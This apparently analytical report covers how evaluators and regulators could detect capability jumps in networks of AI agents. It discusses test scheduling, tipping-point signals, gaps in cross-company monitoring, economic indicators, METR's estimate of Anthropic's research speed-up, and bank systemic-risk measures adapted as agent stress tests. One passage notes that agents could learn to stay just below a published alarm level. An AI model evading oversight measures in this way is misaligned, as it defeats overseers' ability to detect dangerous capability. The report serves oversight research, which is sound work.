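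The numbers are invented, but the model gives a good reason to include probe tasks well above the threshold. If the first few tests miss a crossing, harder ones may still detect it.

The model doesn't include how often evaluators run their tests, but a simple calculation can. If they test every T weeks, each test detects a crossing with probability s, and the crossing happens at a random time between tests, the average delay is

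T × (1/s − 1/2).

A test every four weeks that detects 80% of crossings has an average delay of three weeks. A weekly test that detects only 40% has an average delay of two weeks, so frequent weak tests can detect a crossing sooner than occasional strong ones. This holds only if each test has an independent chance of detecting the crossing. If the evaluator keeps using a poor scaffold that never reveals the capability, testing more often won't help. Bova and colleagues make a similarly pessimistic assumption in their model, where repeating an old test adds no information.

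### Early-warning signs of a tipping point

If capability can jump as a network grows, evaluators would like a warning before the jump. In 2009, the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues reviewed signs that many systems show as they approach a tipping point. The main one is that the system takes longer to recover from small disturbances. A lake close to turning murky, for example, clears more slowly after a storm.

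In a simple model of a system with a tipping point, a fraction a of each disturbance remains one step later, and new random disturbances arrive at every step. As the system approaches its tipping point, a rises towards 1. Each reading then becomes more similar to the previous one, and the variance of the readings grows in proportion to 1/(1 − a²). If a rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples. An evaluator could look for both changes in a log without knowing where the tipping point is.

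The evidence for these signs comes mostly from ecosystems, climate records and similar systems, so they still need a convincing test on populations of AI agents. The search teams that Zheng and colleagues studied would be a good first test, because wrong candidates should multiply more slowly as a team approaches the critical communication degree. An evaluator could plant wrong candidates, track how quickly they spread, and check whether a slowdown predicts later success.

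Success rates are a poor choice for this kind of analysis. With a fixed number of tasks, chance alone makes the variance of a success rate about five times as large at 50% as at 5%, so a growing variance might mean only that the network is gradually getting better. The signs also appear only if the network approaches the tipping point gradually, so they would give no warning if an owner installed a much better orchestrator overnight.

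### Partial views and private data

Nobody can see every network, and even within one organisation, separate monitoring systems may miss what agents do together. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a customer's request that passes from general support to a technical agent, then to account management, back to the technical agent, and to account management again. The request is handled five times when two agents should have been enough, but each group's monitor shows normal activity. Separate monitors could also miss a new capability that depends on several groups.

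Monitoring has larger gaps when a network spans several organisations. Reid and colleagues point out that in open environments no one has the authority to issue and revoke agents' identities across the whole population, so an observer may not know whether two names belong to the same agent. They argue that population-wide monitoring is cheaper to build while these environments are still forming, and may be impossible to add later.

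Companies also have good reason not to share their logs, because these can contain customers' messages, passwords and trade secrets. They could share only the times, senders and recipients of messages. That would be enough to find many clusters, but not to tell whether an agent used what it received or whether the task succeeded. The monitor would then measure activity, which can rise without any gain in capability, as it did when Anthropic's agents flooded a job-scheduling system with requests.

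Agents could learn to stay just below a fixed alarm level if it were published, so Tomašev and colleagues recommend hidden measures that change over time.

Each company could instead score its own clusters and share only the results with an outside overseer. This would protect most of the private data and work well for clusters inside one company. But a cluster that spanned three companies would appear as three smaller ones, and perhaps none of those could do what the whole cluster could. To find the whole cluster, the companies would have to share at least some records of the links between their agents.

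## Economic and usage data as early signals

If agents somewhere in the economy became much more capable as a group, people would probably give them harder jobs, pay for more of their work and stop doing some tasks themselves. Outsiders could see some of these changes without access to any agent network, whereas alarms based on agent logs require the owner's cooperation. Companies that won't share their logs still buy chips, pay for work and publish results. The data cover inputs such as computing power, activity such as agent traffic, and outputs such as finished jobs.

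### Inputs: capacity to run agents

The research group Epoch AI publishes the best series on inputs. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, doubling about every five and a half months. The chips' raw computing power grew only 2.6 times. The estimate combines chip sales with an index, explained in Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Newer chips had improved in both, so each unit of raw computing power could support about 1.8 times as much agent work.

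An evaluator who tracked only chip sales would have had a different impression. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, more slowly than during a surge in 2023. Spending is another possible measure. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but this total doesn't show how much went to agents.

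Computing capacity limits how many agents can run at once. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis replays records of real coding agents on a computer system to find how many it can support per megawatt at an acceptable speed. Multiplying that figure by a data centre's power in megawatts gives a rough maximum for the data centre. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion agents worldwide in the near future, if they all ran on cheap models. The same chips could run far fewer copies of a frontier model. We also can't tell from chip capacity whether anyone has connected the agents to one another.

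### Activity: what people delegate

*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that agents now account for most of the work that AI models do for customers, and businesses' spending on OpenAI's agents overtook their spending on ChatGPT in April 2026. Use inside AI companies is growing even faster. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was recently doubling about every month. That rate can't last long, because it would multiply use by about 4,000 in a year.

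Higher usage doesn't necessarily mean better results. The customer-service team used 5.5 times as many tokens as a single agent without doing better, but its spending would look like rapid progress on a chart.

The length of time an agent works unsupervised seems more closely tied to capability, but it also depends on users' trust. In February 2026, Anthropic published research on how long its coding agent, Claude Code, worked per turn before stopping. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic concluded that better models did not fully explain it. Users may also have become more willing to leave the agent alone.

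Tool connections and payments between agents would reveal more about networks, because they show which agents can use which services and who hires whom. But an owner could inflate the number of payments by having its agents pay one another for trivial jobs, even if the agents gained no new ability.

### Outputs: finished work

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI launched in October 2025, measures paid work most directly. Agents attempt 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for money, and people judge whether a reasonable client would accept the results. The best agent at launch succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Models have since improved so much that this figure is mainly useful as a baseline. The method still suits networks, because the projects stay the same while the agents change, and an evaluator can give the same projects to a single agent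 and to a team on the same budget.

Epoch AI found that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. Some of that increase could come from mathematicians becoming more open about using AI. In August, 6% of preprints credited AI with a substantial research contribution, which is better evidence of capability, although it relies on the authors' own judgement.

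Employment figures are a poor early signal. They respond slowly, and because they also depend on interest rates, trade and many other things, an evaluator would struggle to tell which changes agents caused.

### Measuring a whole company of people and agents

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the fullest attempt so far to measure a whole company of people and agents, and it relies largely on improvements in the company's models, one of its main outputs. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff from August to October and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use.

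The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the company's scores rose before and after October 2025:

speed-up = (points gained per year after) / (points gained per year before).

The result was 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

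The estimated speed-up depends heavily on the baseline. If scores rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 afterwards, progress became 1.9 times faster. But if the earlier period was unusually slow for Anthropic and its normal rate was 13.5 points a year, the speed-up would be only 1.4 times. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, but its models may also be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

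METR also had scores for models that Anthropic had not released, and could date those models by when most employees got access. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos appeared, followed by progress at the old rate, but that the newer internal models make a lasting acceleration more likely. An outsider who relied on public releases would therefore have recognised the change later.

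### How much of the speed-up came from AI

A faster trend is not enough to identify what caused it. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four capability measures had already sped up with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models improved about two to three times as fast as other models. A new training method can therefore produce an acceleration as large as the one at Anthropic.

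METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain Anthropic's speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. The interviews were mixed. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

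Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that METR's estimate gives AI credit for the extra computation used in experiments, which is separate from the computation used to train the final model. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computation)^0.45.

If AI triples research labour and the company also triples its research computation, software progress triples. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of that gain and computation for 45%. Applying the same split to METR's 80% would attribute 44% to AI labour, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half. The split matters for policy because a government could limit research computation, but it matters less for detecting a threshold crossing because the company improves its models at the same rate whatever the split.

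If AI did cause most of the acceleration, it must have sped up individual researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that training computation kept growing at its old rate, so software progress had to make up the difference. If software had supplied half of the earlier progress, its rate would have to triple for the total to double. Experiments need computation as well as labour. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, labour has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, or ninefold. Cotra puts the speed-up of researchers at four to nine times, and perhaps ten once the easiest improvements have gone.

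Anthropic staff gave a similar figure in informal polls in October, saying the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and for counting a missing answer as a "no". Measures of one activity can also mislead, because other work can become the bottleneck, as noted in a discussion Kwa started about Anthropic's code output. If researchers spend half their time coding and the rest of their work gets no faster, even instant coding can only double their progress.

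Experiments avoid some of these problems, but people who delegate a lot are increasingly reluctant to work without AI. In February, METR (2026) reported that its study of software developers was missing many of the tasks on which the developers expected AI to help most, so its estimate of the speed-up was probably too low. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a promising alternative in which everyone uses AI. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster, with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The study was a pilot with one easily measured task, but an evaluator could use the same design to compare a single agent with a team of agents.

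### The redactions and Anthropic's threshold

Outsiders can check only part of METR's reasoning. Anthropic removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, on the grounds that they could help other developers move faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The public can't see the analysis behind this finding, which is one of the most important for predicting a threshold crossing.

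According to Cotra, Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic put the speed-up below a factor of two in the public version of its risk report. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

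Early in November, Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet the threshold. On 10 November it said that it had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. Cotra thought METR's results showed that the company had already crossed the threshold. Even with internal data, the possible dates for the crossing span about four months. A rule that counts expected progress is therefore useful, since a company that waits for clear evidence may act long after the crossing.

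### Whether the indicators lead or lag

Computing capacity is the earliest signal, since someone has to install chips before agents can run on them, but it indicates only what might happen. Activity and outputs are more closely tied to capability, though either can change while capability stays the same.

Spending on agents can rise because their price falls, even if their abilities stay the same. If the price of an agent's work halves and customers buy three times as much, spending rises by 50%. This is a serious problem at present because, as Stewart reports, the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than that of any other transformative technology in history. Conversely, if the law requires a person to approve every decision, use may stay low however good the agents become, then rise suddenly when the law changes.

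Reorganisation causes a longer delay. Companies that adopt a major technology must first retrain staff and redesign how they work. They pay for this immediately, but statistics mostly don't count it as output, so measured productivity falls before it rises. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

For example, suppose a company has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year. It assigns ten of them to redesign its work around agents, and output falls to 90. The following year, all 100 return to production and output reaches 130. An evaluator who judged the agents' ability by productivity would see a 10% loss followed by a 44% gain, even if the company used the same agents throughout.

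Revenue has also been an unreliable early signal. Early in 2026, Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, had grown 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eight times. Revenue growth slowed later in the year, but capability growth didn't. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, above the previous trend (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

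Sales data cannot reveal improvements in models that companies have not released. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes an unreleased model that scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview.

### Dangerous capability without an economic trace

An attacker has good reason to hide a new capability. In an isolated test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the freely available model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, without human help, for about $1,000 each. The total, roughly $6,000, is less than a millionth of Anthropic's quarterly spending on computing, so it would not show up in aggregate data on chips, traffic or revenue.

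Harm is also a late and insensitive signal. Epoch AI polled US adults in June and September 2026 and found no detectable increase in cyber incidents after Claude Fable 5 came out, even though AI models had become much better at finding software flaws. Safeguards may have worked, or defenders may have benefited as much as attackers. A poll could also easily miss a small number of serious attacks. Economic data are therefore more useful for noticing broad, general capability than for ruling out a dangerous one. (Financial measures of systemic risk, covered in the next section, look for harm that could spread between institutions.)

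### Combining indicators with different biases

Indicators are more informative together if different things distort them. A price cut raises agent traffic but shouldn't affect the share of a fixed set of paid projects that agents complete. Leaked answers to those projects could raise that share without affecting traffic. A third indicator is the time people spend supervising each job of a given type. It falls when agents improve, but also when people become careless.

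| Agent traffic | Fixed projects completed | Human time per job | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Flat | Flat | More use of the same capability |
| Flat | Up | Flat | New capability that few people use yet |
| Up | Up | Down | New capability in wide use |
| Up | Flat | Down | People are checking less |

To turn these patterns into a probability, suppose a large gain in capability occurs in one of every ten quarters. The percentages below are invented, but an evaluator could estimate them from past quarters.

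| Signal | How often it appears with a gain | How often it appears without one |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic rises sharply | 60% | 40% |
| More fixed projects completed | 60% | 10% |
| Less human time per job | 50% | 10% |

If the evaluator knows only that traffic has risen, the probability of a gain goes from 10% to 14%. If all three signals appear and their errors are independent, the probability reaches 83%. If traffic rises while the other two signals stay flat, the probability falls to 4%, because growing use is then the better explanation. If traffic stays flat but the other two signals appear, the probability is 69%, so the evaluator could suspect a new capability before most people had started using it.

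These figures assume that the signals' errors are independent. People might supervise agents less because they have read about the improved project scores, in which case those two signals would partly reflect the same evidence. If the two always appeared together, the 83% would fall to 50%. Even 50% would justify testing the networks involved, since none of the three signals can show whether the agents are working together better or using a better model.

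## What financial measures of systemic risk offer

Bank supervisors have already faced a danger that examining banks one at a time did not reveal. *Measuring Systemic Risk* (Acharya, Pedersen and colleagues, 2010) explains that capital rules before the financial crisis of 2007–2009 limited each bank's risk in isolation. But banks had lent to one another and owned similar assets. When some had to sell quickly, prices fell, and other banks with the same assets lost money too.

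Economists use "systemic risk" to mean the risk that a whole system fails through the links and similarities among its members. An AI developer that tests one model at a time could likewise miss a danger that arises from the links and similarities among agents in a network. The analogy with banking is incomplete because evaluators of AI agents have to worry about agents succeeding together at something dangerous, as well as failing together.

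### CoVaR and marginal expected shortfall

The standard measure of a single bank's risk is value at risk, or VaR. A bank's 95% VaR is the loss that it exceeds in only 5% of weeks. Adrian and Brunnermeier, in *CoVaR*, extend this to the whole financial system by calculating the system's VaR given the state of one bank. They then compare a bad week for that bank with a typical one:

ΔCoVaRᵢ = (system's VaR when bank i's loss equals its own VaR) − (system's VaR when bank i has its median result).

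If the system's VaR is 3% in a typical week for the bank and 8% in a bad one, ΔCoVaR is 5 percentage points. The calculation needs only share prices, and Adrian and Brunnermeier used weekly returns for US financial firms from 1971 to 2013. ΔCoVaR doesn't establish what caused the losses. A bank can have a high ΔCoVaR because its troubles spread to others or because it owns the same assets they do.

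Marginal expected shortfall, or MES, reverses the direction. It measures how badly a bank does when the market is in trouble:

MESᵢ = bank i's average loss on the market's worst 5% of days.

Acharya and colleagues took the idea from the way banks divide their own risk among trading desks. The banks' values, weighted by size, add up to the system's average loss on those days. If a bank with 60% of the market loses 5% and another with 40% loses 10%, the system loses 7%. (Other economists have divided the total with the Shapley value.)

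### SRISK

Brownlees and Engle (2017), in *SRISK*, estimate how much capital a bank would lack in a crisis:

SRISK = kD − (1 − k)(1 − LRMES)W.

Here D is the bank's debt, W is the market value of its equity, and k is the fraction of its assets that it should hold as capital. LRMES, the long-run marginal expected shortfall, is the fraction of its equity value that the bank could expect to lose in a crisis.

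A bank with debt of 90 and equity of 10 has assets of 100. If k is 8%, it needs capital of 8 and has 2 to spare. But if a crisis would halve the value of its equity, SRISK is

0.08 × 90 − 0.92 × 0.5 × 10 = 7.2 − 4.6 = 2.6.

A bank that looks sound today would therefore be 2.6 short of capital. Brownlees and Engle add up the shortfalls across the system and ignore banks with a surplus, because one bank's spare capital may not be available to rescue another.

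The calculation needs the bank's accounts, its share price and a definition of a crisis. Brownlees and Engle defined a crisis as a 10% fall in the market over a month. V-Lab's *Global Dynamic MES*, from New York University, uses a 40% fall over six months. It also sets k at 5.5% for European firms because of differences in accounting. With that value, the shortfall in the example would be only 0.2.

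### DebtRank

Battiston, Puliga and colleagues (2012), in *DebtRank*, follow losses from one bank to the next. If bank i defaults, they define its impact on bank j as

impact of i on j = min(1, Aⱼᵢ/Eⱼ),

where Aⱼᵢ is the amount that j has invested in i, and Eⱼ is j's capital. For example, bank B has capital of 10 and has lent 5 to bank A, while bank C has capital of 10 and has lent 4 to B. If A defaults, B's distress is 0.5 and C's is 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. If B accounts for 30% of the network's economic value and C for 40%, A's DebtRank is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.23. Its default would affect 23% of the value in the network. Each bank passes on distress only once, so a circle of loans doesn't multiply the same loss forever.

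Calculating DebtRank requires a record of who has lent to whom, which banks usually keep confidential. Battiston and colleagues used shareholdings as a substitute, for 22 institutions that had borrowed heavily from the US Federal Reserve. The average DebtRank rose from 0.08 early in the crisis to 0.52 at its peak. By then, many institutions could each affect more than 70% of the network's value, although none had more than about 10% of its assets. The correlation between DebtRank and size was always below 0.4, so DebtRank gives information that size alone doesn't. But they advise caution, because the real network of loans may have differed from the network of shareholdings.

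### How the measures have performed

The measures have had some success in identifying vulnerable banks. As early as 2005, SRISK ranked Lehman Brothers, Bear Stearns, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac among the most dangerous US institutions. *Systemic Risk Measures* (Acharya, Brunnermeier and Pierret, 2024) examined CoVaR, MES and SRISK using US data from 1927 to 2023. Institutions with worse readings later had lower returns and more volatile share prices in periods of stress. The measures also helped predict which banks would fail, even after controlling for accounting data. Acharya and Brunnermeier helped develop these measures, but the data cover many crises that happened before the measures existed.

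Predicting when a crisis will come is harder. The published version, Acharya, Brunnermeier and Pierret's *Systemic Risk Measures* (2025), reports that the measures are better at ranking institutions during a period of stress than at predicting outcomes for the whole system. They rose during the Great Depression but not before it. Adrian and Brunnermeier explain that such warnings generally come late because banks tend to take more risk when markets are calm. They therefore also built a forward-looking version of ΔCoVaR from characteristics that change more slowly, such as a bank's size and how much it has borrowed. Its values from late 2006 would have predicted more than a third of the ΔCoVaR during the financial crisis that followed. An evaluator of AI agents likewise has reason to track the agents' tools and permissions as well as their recent behaviour.

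The measures also rank banks differently. *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Systemic Risk Measures* (Benoit, Colletaz and colleagues, 2011) compared them on large US institutions from 2000 to 2010 and found that on most days, no institution was in the top ten on all three. Some difference is natural because the measures are designed to capture different things, but simpler statistics already capture much of the same information. Rankings by MES closely matched rankings by beta, which is how strongly a share moves with the market, and rankings by SRISK closely matched rankings by total liabilities. A single ordinary factor could explain 83% to 100% of the variation in the measures. Benoit and colleagues also point out that nobody can observe a bank's true contribution to systemic risk, even afterwards, so there is no correct ranking to check against.

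Statistical error is another serious problem. Danielsson, James and colleagues (2011), in *Model Risk of Systemic Risk Models*, judged the signal from MES and CoVaR to be "highly unreliable". In a later paper, *Can We Prove a Bank Guilty of Creating Systemic Risk?* (Danielsson, James and colleagues, 2015), they calculated how reliable a measure would have to be for a regulator to use it. The regulator can require extra capital from every bank or only from those that the measure identifies as risky beyond reasonable doubt. Targeting is cheaper if the measure identifies at least this share of the risky banks:

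(H − C)/(H − sC).

If crises are expected to cost 2.64% of national output a year (H), requiring extra capital from every bank costs 0.72% a year (C), and 10% of banks are risky (s), the measure has to identify about 75% of the risky banks. In the main test, on the 200 largest US financial firms, MES identified 39% and CoVaR 6%.

A regulator of agent networks could use the same formula. If 10% of networks were dangerous and safeguarding every network would cost half as much as the harm it prevented, tests would have to identify at least 53% of the dangerous networks for targeted safeguards to be better. The formula assumes that safeguards work perfectly and that tests never flag a safe network, so the true threshold could be higher.

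### Translating the measures to agents

To use any of these measures on agents, an evaluator needs substitutes for the financial data.

| In finance | Measuring shared failures | Measuring collective capability |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | An agent, or all of one owner's agents | An agent with its memory and tools |
| Loss | Share of tasks that fail | No equivalent, because the event is a gain |
| Balance sheet | Dependencies and spare capacity | Skills, permissions and budget |
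| Market price | Regular readings of the failure rate | Regular scores on probe tasks |
| Crisis | A period when many agents fail | An improvement such as a stronger model |

Financial measures of systemic risk adapt fairly well to shared failures among agents. To adapt marginal expected shortfall (MES), the evaluator would calculate each agent's failure rate during the network's worst 5% of hours. Two agents might each fail on 5% of tasks overall, but in those hours the first might fail on 6% and the second on 60%. The second agent probably shares a weakness with the rest of the network.

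A version of ΔCoVaR would compare the network's failure rate during an agent's bad hours with the rate during its typical hours. This would need a lot of data, since a year of weekly readings contains only two or three weeks in the worst 5%. Hourly readings would give 438 such hours, but a single day-long outage could account for 24 of them. Failure rates also give less warning than share prices, because investors can mark down a bank's shares before it loses any money, while a failure rate changes only after agents begin to fail.

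SRISK's basic idea also carries over, although its formula doesn't. Suppose a company needs its agents to complete 700 jobs an hour and they can complete 1,000. If it lost its main model supplier, and 60% of that capacity as a result, it would be 300 jobs an hour short.

DebtRank is the easiest measure to adapt. The evaluator replaces the share of a bank's capital at risk with the share of an agent's work that would stop if another agent failed. But like the leave-one-out method, DebtRank gives no weight to parts that have backups, so the evaluator would have to treat two interchangeable suppliers as one.

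Collective capability is much harder to fit into these formulas. An evaluator could reverse ΔCoVaR and study the network's best weeks instead of its worst, but a good week may only mean that the tasks were easy. Past data are also scarce, because a network crosses a given threshold for the first time only once, while decades of share prices include hundreds of very bad days.

Capability also doesn't add up the way money does. Adding the agents' separate contributions would count overlapping abilities twice and miss any that the agents have only as a group.

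### Similarity and concentration

Measures of concentration need much less adaptation. Battiston and colleagues used the Herfindahl index to find how many borrowers really mattered to the Federal Reserve:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²,

where each s is one borrower's share of the total debt. The reciprocal, 1/H, gives the effective number of borrowers. An evaluator can use the share of a network's work that each model does instead. If one model does 80% of the work and two others do 10% each, H is 0.66 and the effective number of models is only about 1.5.

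The evaluator should repeat the calculation for cloud providers and shared stores, because agents with different models may still depend on the same data centre. In October 2025, an Amazon Web Services outage knocked several companies offline, including Lloyds Banking Group, according to Claims Journal's *UK Lawmakers Call for AI Stress Tests on Banks as Risks Mount* (2026). Because the index counts different models as independent, the evaluator should also measure correlated errors.

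A concentration index also has a limited use in measuring capability. If one model does 80% of a network's work, upgrading that model could change most of the network at once. The index can't predict whether the network would cross a capability threshold, but it can help identify which upgrades make retesting the network most important.

### Mandatory exposure reports

Battiston and colleagues had to guess at the network of loans because the real data were confidential. Regulators can avoid this by requiring institutions to report their exposures. A similar report from an owner of AI agents could list the models and suppliers the owner uses, the data stores its agents share with others, the agents' permissions and spending limits, and the outside agents they regularly hire.

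An overseer could combine these reports to find groups of agents that would be missed by monitoring only one company's logs. One company might report agents that find software flaws, and another might report agents with access to hospital networks. Neither report would be alarming alone, but if both listed the same message board, the overseer would have good reason to test the agents together. The reports wouldn't cover anyone who didn't file one, including most criminals, and the collected data would be a valuable target for hackers.

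Britain has part of such a system in its critical third parties regime, which lets financial regulators oversee suppliers whose failure could threaten financial stability. *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026) reports that the government had designated no suppliers by April 2026. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that Members of Parliament criticised the finance ministry for not committing to include major AI and cloud companies by the end of the year. The regime also addresses suppliers' failures rather than what agents could do together.

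### A stress test for an agent network

In a stress test, a supervisor specifies a bad scenario, such as a deep recession, and calculates whether each bank would have enough capital left. Stress tests carry over to agents better than the market measures do, because they require neither share prices nor a record of past crises. Their main weakness is that they cover only the scenarios someone thought of. Acharya and colleagues, in their study of the years since 1927, criticize bank stress tests for this and recommend using market measures alongside them.

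A test for shared failures should use a scenario that worsens conditions, as bank stress tests do, but a test for dangerous capability should use one that improves the agents.

| Part of the test | Shared failures | Dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|
| Starting information | Suppliers, dependencies and backups | Skills, stores, tools and permissions |
| Scenario | The main model goes offline, or someone plants false notes in a shared store | The agents get a stronger model, a better orchestrator or a larger budget |
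| Reactions to include | Agents rush to the same backup and overload it | Agents reorganise and share what they learn |
| Result to measure | Essential jobs still completed | Success rate on dangerous tasks |
| Pass mark | Enough jobs for the service to continue | A rate safely below the danger threshold |

The scenarios have to suit the network. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) apply the concept of systemic risk to agents in an electricity grid and a welfare system, and argue that the risks depend on the field in which the agents work. Agents that trade electricity might all buy at once or keep prices high without an explicit agreement, whereas the main danger in the welfare system is that agents gradually begin to score people's social behaviour.

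A capability test should also try improvements together, because their combined effect can be larger than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a network becomes dangerous when it succeeds at a cyberattack 50% of the time, and it currently succeeds 20% of the time. A stronger model alone raises the rate to 32%, and another network's skill library alone raises it to 28%. Adding the two gains gives a forecast of 40%, but with both changes the network might succeed 55% of the time. It would then pass the danger threshold despite being well below it today, just as the bank in the SRISK example has enough capital now but would fall short in a crisis.

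Testing six possible improvements individually and in all 15 pairs, at 96 runs per test, takes about 2,000 runs per task. The evaluator should use an isolated copy of the network and give it stand-ins for the outside agents it could normally hire. Without the stand-ins, the test could underestimate what the network can do.

### Trials by central banks

The Bank of England has done the most visible work on stress tests for AI. In January 2026, a parliamentary committee urged it and the Financial Conduct Authority to run AI-specific stress tests, according to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026). Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, replied in April that the Bank was already analysing AI scenarios. She also described simulations, developed with other countries' authorities, to find out when AI trading agents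 would herd, or all buy or sell together.

These simulations come closer to a group test than the Bank's other projects. According to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's report of a June 2026 speech by Breeden, the partners are the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank, and the work also covers circuit breakers and emergency stop switches. But herding results from a lack of diversity among agents and does not mean that the group has gained a new ability.

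In November, the Bank announced that its 2027 operational resilience test would include threats from advanced AI (Business Quarter, *Bank plans frontier AI stress test*, 2026). The test will examine how financial institutions respond to sophisticated cyber incidents and the resulting disruption. It could show whether banks would withstand an attack by a network of agents, but not whether any existing network could carry one out.

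In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the major economies, published a report on monitoring AI adoption, and it made sound practices for financial institutions' use of AI a priority for 2026, according to Breeden. Surveys of adoption could supply some of the data for exposure reports. To help measure collective capability, the surveys would also have to record which agents can work together and what each can access.
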